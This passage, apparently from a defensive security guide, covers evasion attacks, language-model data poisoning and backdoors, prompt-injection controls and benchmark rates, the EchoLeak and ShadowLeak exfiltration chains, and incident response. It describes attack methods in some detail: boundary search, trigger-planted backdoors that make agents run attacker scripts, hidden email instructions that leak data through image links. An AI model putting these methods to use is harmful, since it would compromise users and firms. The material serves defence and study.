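Even without the scores, the thief can find the boundary between the two verdicts. The thief can take one payment that the model blocks and another that it approves, then try one halfway between them. The answer shows which half contains the boundary. Ten such queries narrow its position to about a thousandth of the original distance. The thief then looks for a direction in which the boundary is closer to the payment that the model should block. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient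 Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) calls attacking without scores substantially harder, but presents a faster way to do it. Hiding scores therefore makes an attack harder, but the model still misclassifies the same inputs. The firm can still show the scores to its own analysts, who need them to decide which alerts to read first.

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) measured how many queries attacks needed against an ImageNet classifier that returned only labels, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The median was 3,591 for the HopSkipJump attack and 328 for RayS. An early attack of this type had needed more than 100,000. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) says label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, a pattern that monitoring software can look for,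 but a defender should plan for the lower figures. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would spread HopSkipJump over four days and wouldn't slow RayS.

A limit on flagged queries is more promising. A query is flagged when the model puts it in the class the attacker wants to avoid, as when a fraud model blocks a payment. Debenedetti and colleagues write the attacker's cost as:

cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × cost of being flagged)

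A query usually costs the attacker very little, but a flagged query can get the attacker's account closed. RayS made 244 flagged queries and HopSkipJump made 1,789. If the firm closed an account after 20 flagged queries, RayS would need 13 accounts and HopSkipJump 90. Debenedetti and colleagues then designed a version of RayS that makes 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flagged queries and would need only five or six accounts. This version makes more unflagged queries, so a limit on total queries is still worth having alongside the limit on flagged ones.

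*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders, if someone is monitoring them. But attackers can buy accounts cheaply in some markets, and strict limits can lock out honest customers. These limits also don't affect an attacker who works on a separate model and submits only the finished input. *How stealthy is stealthy?* reports that these transferred attacks work less well than attacks that query the target, so query limits at least push attackers towards a weaker method.

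### Provenance records, hashes and signatures

Preventing data poisoning starts with knowing where the data came from. A provenance record lists who collected a dataset, from which sources, and how it has been changed since. If a supplier is compromised, the firm can use the record to find every model trained on that supplier's data. The record is less helpful for text from the public web, because the firm may not be able to find out who wrote it.

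Hashes and signatures protect data after it is collected. A hash is a file's cryptographic fingerprint, and a digital signature shows who vouched for the file. If a dataset is a list of web addresses, the publisher can include a hash of each page. If an attacker later buys a domain and replaces a page, the new page won't match the published hash, and a firm downloading the pages can discard it.

If the attacker altered the page before the publisher calculated the hash, the poisoned page will match the hash. A hash shows only that the data hasn't changed since then, so hashes and signatures are useful mainly against tampering in storage or in transit.

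### How 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controlled. This made large models look safer, because 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage or the number of poisoned documents.

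They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

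The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success and saw rises above 200. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

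The result has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might need more documents. The largest model was small by commercial standards. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar backdoor. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) cites the original result in a discussion that calls such compromises durable, which this experiment did not show.

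Later studies differ on whether backdoors survive further training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, and training on clean human preference data switched it off. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut a basic backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in one model and 49% in another, and reinforcement learning didn't remove the rest.

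Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, came closest to answering the question Souly and colleagues had left open. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script the attacker chose. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, one trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. The agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with that trigger, and for 10.5% of prompts when the trigger was a rare string of symbols.

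Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data in that experiment, or about 100 million tokens. That is roughly 240 times as much as Souly's 250 documents, so the two results can't simply be combined. The attack still succeeded some of the time at the lowest rate, which was about 500,000 tokens. A defender shouldn't assume that later training will clean a poisoned model.

### Checking a dataset by sampling

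Suppose a firm has 10 million documents, 250 of which are poisoned, and its staff read 10,000 chosen at random. The expected number of poisoned documents in the sample is:

10,000 × 250 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.25

Each document has a 0.0025% chance of being poisoned, so the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.000025)^10,000 ≈ 0.22

After reading 10,000 documents, the staff have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. If they recognise only half of the poisoned documents they see, their chance of recognising at least one is about 12%. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, they would need to read nearly 120,000 documents. The chance is lower for larger datasets, because the attacker still needs about 250 documents while the same sample covers less of the data. With 100 million documents, reading 10,000 gives about a 2.5% chance of seeing one.

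Random sampling works reasonably well for estimating common problems, such as wrong labels, but poorly for finding rare sabotage. Software that scans every document should do better. The poisoned documents in Souly's experiment shared a trigger phrase and contained long stretches of random tokens, so a filter could look for either. But an attacker can write more natural text. Some documents in Hu's experiment looked like routine notes about software changes and stated as fact that a certain file path calls for a certain command.

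In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made poisoned data that was even harder to filter. They told one model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to everyday questions. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject and trained other models on the rest, which included such things as a temperature conversion. Those models still came to favour the United Kingdom. None of 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped the attack, including one that used a model told exactly how the attack worked and one that rewrote every answer.

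This attack depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, and in the main experiments all the training examples were poisoned. The threat therefore comes mostly from whoever supplies a large part of a fine-tuning dataset. A firm can reduce that risk by limiting how much data it takes from any one supplier, but such a limit would do little against an attack that uses 250 documents scattered across the web. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance, checks on the dataset as a whole and audits of the finished model. In their tests, the audits caught the attack only some of the time, and did worse when it had a trigger.

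### Quarantining and testing what the firm buys

Quarantine means keeping outside data and models on an isolated system until someone has checked them. It works best against conventional malware. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file, and opening it on an isolated machine limits the damage. A format that stores only the model's parameters removes much of this risk.

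A backdoor is harder to find because the model works normally until the trigger appears in its input. In Hu's experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%. On a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned models never issued the malicious command. Passing a firm's usual performance tests is therefore almost no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

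The firm can improve its chances of finding a backdoor by testing with material from its own environment, such as real file paths, supplier names and document templates, since a targeted attacker might use any of these as a trigger. It should also run each prompt many times, because a backdoor may act on only some attempts. These tests can't rule out a trigger that nobody thought to try.

### The joint supply-chain guidance

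Australia has led government guidance on buying and building AI components safely. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes made in March 2026, when agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined the revision. The additions include quarantining and testing data, testing model performance, and revising risk management to account for AI.

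*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services in turn. For most risks, it gives a question to ask a supplier and the matching identifiers from NIST's taxonomy. For data poisoning, for example, the question is how the supplier ensures that nobody has tampered with the training data. The identifiers include backdoor poisoning, which is missing from the 11 worked controls in NIST's overlay outline.

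The guidance recommends a bill of materials for AI, which lists a system's components and can include the sources of its training data. It also recommends a registry of approved model versions, but notes that a hash can't reveal changes made before publication. It further suggests training several models on different parts of the data and investigating when their answers differ. This could expose poisoned data confined to one part, but a backdoor would usually make the models disagree only when its trigger appears. The guidance says this method may cost too much for lower-risk systems.

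The agencies map risks to NIST's identifiers but don't map each safeguard to a risk. They list threats to data and then safeguards for data, so readers have to work out which safeguard helps with which threat. The agencies let each organisation set its own priorities and give no measurements of how well the safeguards work.

NCSC-NZ's claim that adversarial training can also improve a model's overall performance is too optimistic. That may happen in some cases, but when Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or similar design, almost none of the robust models did better on unaltered images, and the largest improvement was 0.4 points. A manager who relied on the claim might approve adversarial training without planning for the loss of accuracy.

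### Ordinary practice and new practice

The guidance says that existing security practice still applies to AI, and most of the controls against these two attacks do have a close relative that security teams already use:

| Control | Function | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models | Identify | Software inventory |
| Adversarial testing | Identify | Penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in |
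| Adversarial training | Protect | None |
| Input checks | Protect | Input validation |
| Query limits | Protect | Rate limits and account lockouts |
| Hidden confidence scores | Protect | Login errors that don't reveal whether a username exists |
| Provenance records | Identify | Software bill of materials |
| Hashes and signatures | Protect | The same practice |
| Dataset validation | Identify | Data-quality checks, which don't look for sabotage |
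| Quarantine | Protect | Opening suspicious files on an isolated machine |
| Backdoor testing | Identify | None |

The security team mainly has to extend the ordinary controls to datasets and model files, which data scientists often manage by themselves. Adversarial training and backdoor testing are new, and adversarial testing and dataset validation require enough new skill that a security team probably can't do them alone. These four controls also give less definite results. A penetration tester can show that a patch has fixed a particular vulnerability, but someone testing a model for evasion gets a percentage that applies only to one set of attacks and one assumed limit on the attacker.

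## Which controls address direct and indirect prompt injection?

Web developers who are new to prompt injection often look for something like a parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection by keeping a website visitor's text separate from the database command. David C argues that language models offer no such separation. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults made the attacks rare only after a decade of breaches. He worries that companies will repeat this pattern if they build language models into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection.

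David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker doesn't have. For example, a user might name a protected file as the place to save an invoice, and a billing program that can write to any folder might overwrite it. A programmer can fix this by making the program check the user's permissions first. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no equivalent fix. He advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker who gets text into the prompt can use every tool the model can use.

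### Building the separation outside the model

Some researchers have tried to put the missing separation in the software around the model. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google and the Swiss university ETH, is one of the first major publications on this approach, according to David C. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL divides work between two language models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the total in an invoice email and enter it in a spreadsheet. A privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program that opens the email, extracts the total and enters it in the spreadsheet. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the total. If the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the quarantined model may be misled by it but can't forward anything, and the privileged model never reads it.

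This resembles a parameterised query, because the software fixes the command before the untrusted text arrives. But an attacker could still change the data. If the user had asked the assistant to send a report to an address given in the email, the attacker could supply a different address without altering the plan. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, and ordinary software checks the labels before any tool runs. That software could refuse to send a confidential report to an address that came from an outsider.

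According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. So developers can build much of the separation, but this doesn't contradict David C, because the quarantined model is still just as easy to fool. It could return the wrong total, and the labels wouldn't reveal the error. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't defend against direct injection.

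CaMeL seems best suited to tasks whose steps are clear in advance. A request such as "deal with whatever my emails ask for" gives the privileged model little to plan. Someone also has to write the policies on who may read what. The privileged model writes its plans in Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of the language make it hard to give strong guarantees about where data can flow.

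### Keeping the model from being misled

Most controls against prompt injection either try to stop the model from following the attacker's text or limit the harm if it does. Screening, marking and training are controls of the first kind.

Screening software inspects text before the model acts on it. Attackers can easily reword an attack to evade a list of forbidden phrases, so developers now mostly train classifiers to recognise suspicious text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses what it calls probes to inspect whatever a tool returns, such as the text of a web page. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document reporting the model's test results, shows that the probes cut the share of successful attacks in coding tasks from 0.56% to 0.18%. They helped less when an older model, Opus 4.8, operated a computer through its graphical interface, where the rate fell from 7.14%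 to 5.11%.

Email is particularly hard to screen because ordinary messages often contain instructions, such as "please send me the signed contract". Attackers have also defeated many published filters by adapting to them, so a good score against a fixed list of known attacks may be falsely reassuring.

Marking means labelling retrieved text as untrusted, for instance by putting tags around it and telling the model not to follow instructions inside them. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting and combines it with hardened system prompts and a screening product, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. David C says marking makes injection harder, though the model can still follow instructions inside the tags.

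Developers also train models to resist injection, much as adversarial training hardens an image classifier. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses in OpenAI's models so that the company can fix them before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 99.79% of indirect injections failed against Astra, up from 96.23% against the previous model. However, OpenAI used GPT-Red in both the training and the test, so the score partly reflects how well Astra resists the kind of attacker it was trained against.

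### Limiting what a misled model can do

The simplest way to limit the damage is to remove tools the assistant does not need. An assistant that only summarises email does not need to send any, and if the firm removes the sending tool, no message can restore it.

The assistant should also have no more access than the person using it. If a junior employee's assistant runs under an account that can read everyone's salary, the employee could obtain the salaries through a direct injection. Matching the assistant's permissions to the employee's removes that opportunity. It does much less against indirect injection, because the attacker usually wants data the victim can read.

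David C therefore recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have almost no access. This makes the assistant less useful. For example, it couldn't check the user's calendar to answer a stranger's meeting request.

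Human approval means that a person must agree before the agent takes a risky action. How well this works depends largely on whether the model or the software decides when to ask. OpenAI gives its agents a written confirmation policy that tells the model when to pause, and has tested it in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but not injections. The policy cut unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, from 38.0% to 7.4%. With Astra, the overall rate of harmful outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. For an earlier model, thezvi's *GPT 5.5* reports a score of 94% for confirmations in general and almost 100% for financial transactions, though thezvi worries that this may not carry over to risks nobody thought to test.

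If the model decides when to ask for approval, an injected instruction might cause it to skip the request. It's safer for the software to require approval whenever the agent calls a risky tool, and to show the user the real recipient and contents rather than the model's description of them. A person who sees dozens of routine requests a day will probably stop reading them, so the firm should require approval only for the few actions that could do serious harm.

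Developers have also begun to check the agent's actions automatically. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run and an open-source sandbox that security teams can audit. The classifier can make mistakes. A sandbox with no network connection blocks every upload, but most useful agents need some network access. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

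### Where each attack belongs

The same control can be useful against one kind of injection and nearly useless against the other:

| Control | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Covers one input box and a known account | Must cover every source, and let ordinary requests through |
| Permissions no wider than the user's | The user can't reach anyone else's data | The attacker can still reach the user's data |
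| Approval by the user | Little use, since the user is the attacker | Useful if the user can see what will happen |
| Separating untrusted content from tools | Little use, since the design trusts the user's request | The strongest protection |

Once a firm has matched the assistant's permissions to the user's, a direct injection can mostly affect only what the model says. The user might extract the system prompt or get the chatbot to produce forbidden text. The remaining controls are screening input, training the model to put the operator's instructions first, and limiting or suspending accounts that repeatedly attempt injections. In the SP 800-53 catalogue, these fit most naturally under SI-10, on input validation. A public chatbot that runs under a powerful shared account is an exception, because a direct injection could also expose other people's data.

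Indirect injection fits better under access control and data flow, because the firm can't know in advance who will write to its staff or what their messages will look like. But it can decide what the assistant may access while reading those messages, and where information may go afterwards. The matching controls are AC-6 (least privilege) and AC-4 (information flow enforcement).

OpenAI's results are consistent with this division. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. Resisting indirect attacks is probably harder to learn because the model has to use the information in retrieved text while ignoring any instructions mixed into it, whereas for direct attacks it only has to learn that the operator outranks the user.

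A low attack success rate in one direct test doesn't mean that long conversations are safe. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models by Cisco, which sells security products. Depending on the model, success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-message attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for attacks spread over several messages. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7%. Cisco calls all of these attacks prompt injections, but some tried to elicit content such as hate speech, which NIST would class as jailbreaking. The study therefore covers a wider range of misuse than OpenAI's test of whether users can override the operator.

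### What the published figures measure

Published success rates for indirect injection depend on what the agent is doing, how many attempts the attacker gets and which safeguards are on. The table below gives Anthropic's July 2026 results for two models with extended reasoning on. In the last two columns, the first number in each cell is the rate without added safeguards and the second is the rate with them.

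| Model | Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 | 7.03%, 2.09% | 23, 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13, 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | Graphical interface | 200 | 7.14%, 5.11% | 7, 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | Graphical interface | 200 | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1, 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | Web browser | 10 | 31.5%, 0.08% | 81, 1 of 129 |
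| Opus 5 | Web browser | 10 | 3.70%, 0% | 11, 0 of 129 |

The safeguards in the browser tests were stronger because they combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic calls this combination auto mode. It reduced the attack success rate to zero even for Mythos 5, which let 29.7% of the attacks through without it. For a firm choosing a browser agent, whether auto mode is on therefore probably matters more than which of these models the agent uses. The results don't show how much each part of auto mode contributed.

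Based on the last row, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the model nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. That row's zero success rate applies only with auto mode on and ten attempts per scenario. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, attacks could still work in up to about 2.3% of real situations, at 95% confidence. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

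Rates from different tests are easy to misread. In Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, Opus 4.5 let through 8.0% of browser attacks without added safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. In a table that Anthropic published in May 2026, summarised by VentureBeat, the rate fell with each generation, from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Given that decline, the gap between Opus 4.5's 8.0% and Opus 4.8's 31.5% is more likely to come from a harder test than from a worse model.

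Independent benchmarks make it easier to compare models, but only when the results come from the same edition. Gray Swan, a security company, worked with government institutes and AI developers to build a benchmark from attacks it collected in a public competition. Anthropic used 1,130 of these attacks and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used a set of 1,810 attacks and reported 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because Sol did worse on OpenAI's set than on Anthropic's.

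Even the ranking of models can change with the test. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, 2.94% of attacks succeeded against Luna, another model in the GPT-5.6 family, compared with 3.77% against Sol. On Anthropic's Gray Swan set, the rate for Luna was 43.9%, more than twice Sol's. A buyer who saw only one of these results could choose the wrong model.

In more recent results, resistance to prompt injection still varies widely between models. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported. The cheaper Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when using a graphical interface, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Gray Swan now also runs a public tracker. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models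 Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the tracker's attack success rates as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for an Nvidia model, but doesn't state how many attempts the attacker had.

### How small rates accumulate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

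1 − (1 − p)^n

If each injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.01%.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan results at three points, which allow a comparison with the formula:

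| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Once attacks have succeeded in the easy ones, further attempts are mostly against the hard ones. The graphical-interface tests of Opus 5 are an extreme case. The 0.54% success rate corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. The average therefore greatly understates the risk to a firm whose work resembles that scenario.

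Repeated attempts can still turn a modest success rate into a serious one. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards on, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

In some respects, these tests make attacks easier than they usually are in practice. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they are targeting, and that every attempt risks being noticed. But an attacker can spread the attempts across many victims. If 1,000 assistants read the same poisoned web page and each has an independent 0.2% chance of following its instructions, the chance that at least one does is about 86%.

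### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a user's email and files. It let an outsider steal private information by sending one email, without the victim clicking anything. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the service in May and published an advisory in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

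Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public accounts. The last column below draws mainly on the controls they propose.

| Step | What the attacker got past or used | Control that could have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| An email with hidden instructions arrives | The injection classifier, because the text looked like a normal request to a person | Better screening, though new wording might defeat it |
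| The user asks about internal work, and Copilot retrieves the email | Copilot searched outside mail together with internal files | Using only internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones |
| Copilot follows the instructions and picks out sensitive details | The model couldn't reliably tell the email from the user's request | Separating the model that reads untrusted text from the one that plans |
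| Copilot puts the details into a web address in its answer | The link filter, which missed a less common way of writing links | Allowing only approved formats and domains in answers |
| The user's software tries to load an image from that address | Automatic image loading | Loading no outside images |
| A Microsoft Teams service fetches the address | The list of approved domains, which included this service | Making the service fetch only addresses that the firm has approved |

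Two common restrictions already applied to Copilot, which could read only what the victim could read and couldn't send email by itself. An assessor could have confirmed both and still missed the problem, because displaying an image didn't look like an action. Human approval would have helped only if the software had required it for loading images. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so showing the sources of each answer might have alerted the user, but only after the data had leaked.

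Reddy and Gujral link three of the six steps (the link, the image and the Teams service) to AC-4, the control on information flow. The earlier crosswalk of threats and SP 800-53 controls doesn't list AC-4 among its examples for prompt injection. A team that relied on that crosswalk might have focused on screening email and limiting access, and given too little attention to how data could leave.

Their judgments about which controls would have worked call for some caution, because they neither reproduced the attack nor ran experiments. In the text, they say that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used outside email to answer questions about internal projects, but their table lists the same control as failing to stop the leak. The text is more convincing, because Copilot can't follow the email's instructions if the email isn't in its prompt. They also recommend a "hard separation" of trusted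 and untrusted text, but their example is a set of tags around the email, and the model could still ignore those tags.

Blocking one route for leaking data doesn't necessarily block the others. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier injection in the same product, which hid private data in a link that the victim had to click. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024, and six months later the EchoLeak researchers found a route that needed no click. When Amazon had a similar problem with links in its business assistant, it stopped displaying links altogether, a cruder fix that leaves attackers less to work around.

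The restriction also has to apply where the request originates. In the 2025 ShadowLeak attack, hidden text in an email instructed ChatGPT's research agent to collect private information from the user's Gmail account and visit a web address containing that information. The agent sent the request from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's browser, so a browser rule against unapproved domains, which could have stopped EchoLeak, would have had no effect. The service would have had to restrict which addresses the agent could visit after reading private mail.

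## How do security teams detect, contain and recover from these attacks?

In EchoLeak, the attacker's email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so a victim would have had little reason to call the security team. When an attack gets past the preventive controls, the security team usually has to find it in whatever records the system kept.

### What to record

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) lists 12 fields to log for each interaction with an AI system. CoSAI is an industry project under the standards consortium OASIS Open. Suppose a user asks an email assistant for a summary, and a hidden instruction in one email makes the assistant also forward a contract to a stranger. The prompt field shows that the user asked only for a summary. The retrieved documents include the email with the instruction, the tool calls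 show where the contract went, and the output shows what the user saw. The model version matters because the vendor may have replaced the model since the incident. A shared session identifier links these records.

Security teams would miss this attack if they logged only prompts and answers, because the request was harmless and the answer may look like a normal summary.

A malware scanner has no prompt, so the equivalent record is the submitted file, the account that sent it, the score, the verdict and the model version. For data poisoning, the important records are training records that show who changed a dataset and which version of it trained which model. CoSAI adds that user inputs may end up in future training data, so a firm should also track which inputs are used that way.

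### From the log to an alert

Most security operations centers collect logs in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which converts records from many sources to a common format and runs detection rules on them. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends sending AI events there and linking them with network and login records. For example, a tool call to an unfamiliar address looks more serious if the network log shows a large upload a second later.

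Each rule can carry the ATLAS identifier of the technique it looks for, so that analysts can see which techniques have no rule. Here are some possible rules:

| Attack | Example of a rule | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | One account submits many near-identical files until the verdict changes | AML.T0015 |
| Data poisoning | A training file changes without an approved request | AML.T0020 |
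| Direct prompt injection | An answer contains part of the system prompt | AML.T0051.000 |
| Indirect prompt injection | The assistant reads outside content, then calls a tool that the user's request didn't need | AML.T0051.001 |

These rules look for behaviour rather than particular phrases, which attackers can easily change. Their alerts still need interpretation, since a changed training file may be an engineer's mistake. The rule that detects such changes would also miss data that was already bad when the firm collected it.

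### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

People type medical details, passwords and complaints about colleagues into chatbots. A full prompt log stores all of this in one place, where analysts can read it and an intruder could steal it. CoSAI calls the prompt text crucial for detecting injection. It also recommends using privacy controls, filtering personal information and deciding on retention when the system is designed, but it leaves the retention period to each organisation.

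Measures that protect privacy can also remove evidence. A filter that deletes email addresses would delete the address the attacker sent the stolen data to. Storing only a hash of each retrieved web page exposes less data. However, if the attacker later edits the page, the analyst can prove that it changed but cannot read the original instruction.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text briefly and the less revealing fields for longer. A firm might keep encrypted prompts and outputs for 30 days, and account names, document identifiers, tool calls and model versions for a year. If a session triggered an alert, the firm would keep its full text for longer. If nobody noticed an attack until day 31, the full text would already have been deleted. Poisoning can take months to surface, so training records need a separate, longer retention period.

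### Ten thousand alerts for 95 attacks

Even an accurate detector can overwhelm a SOC when attacks are rare. Suppose a firm's assistants read 1,000,000 documents a day, of which 100 contain malicious instructions. A detector catches 95% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

true alerts = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of alerts that are real = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

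Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the day's alerts need about 841 hours of work, or 105 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Catching all 100 malicious documents would raise the share of real alerts only to about 0.99%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless document in 10,500.

The firm can get closer to this by combining signals. Suppose ten of the 95 malicious documents it caught made an assistant call an unexpected tool, and such a call also happens by coincidence after one in 1,000 false alerts. An urgent queue that requires both signals would contain about 20 alerts, half of them real. Software could quarantine the other flagged documents for later review. But attacks that the document detector missed would not reach the urgent queue, so the firm should keep a separate rule for the most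 dangerous tool calls.

The same arithmetic affects published results. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a study of poisoned text-summarisation models, reports 92.6% precision for its detector, meaning that 92.6% of what it flagged was poisoned. The study compares recovery methods on data that is 10% poisoned. If the precision figure comes from data with a similar share of poison, the detector's precision would be only about 1% on the million documents above. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic as well as the detection rate.

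### The first hour

Triage means deciding whether an alert is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. When the alert involves an AI assistant, it helps to establish early whether the model only produced text or also took an action. An assistant that is still forwarding mail needs an immediate response, while a failed injection can wait a few hours.

In the case of the forwarded contract, the analyst should first disable the sending tool, then revoke the assistant's credentials. Changing the user's password may not be enough, because assistants often hold their own access tokens. The firm should also replace any passwords or keys in the messages the assistant sent. The analyst then quarantines the malicious email and searches for copies in other mailboxes.

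CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment. This is good advice when containment involves deleting a document or clearing an assistant's memory, because both destroy evidence. But there is no reason to wait for the copies before disabling a tool to stop a leak, because disabling it destroys no evidence.

The first steps differ by attack:

| Attack | Containment | Copy before cleaning up |
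|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Block the account and send similar inputs to a person | The exact input, its score and the model version |
| Data poisoning | Stop retraining and take the affected model out of use | The dataset, training settings and model files |
| Direct prompt injection | Suspend the session or account | The conversation and the system prompt |
| Indirect prompt injection | Disable tools, revoke credentials and isolate the source | The content as retrieved, the assistant's memory and its tool calls |

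CoSAI also suggests containment steps for different system designs. For an assistant with memory, the team can isolate the session and reset the memory. For one that searches a document store, the team can quarantine the source. For a basic chatbot, CoSAI suggests stricter filters and a lower temperature, which makes the output less random. Lowering the temperature seems a weak defence, because a model that usually follows an injected instruction will probably still follow it at a lower setting.

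### Evidence from a model that varies

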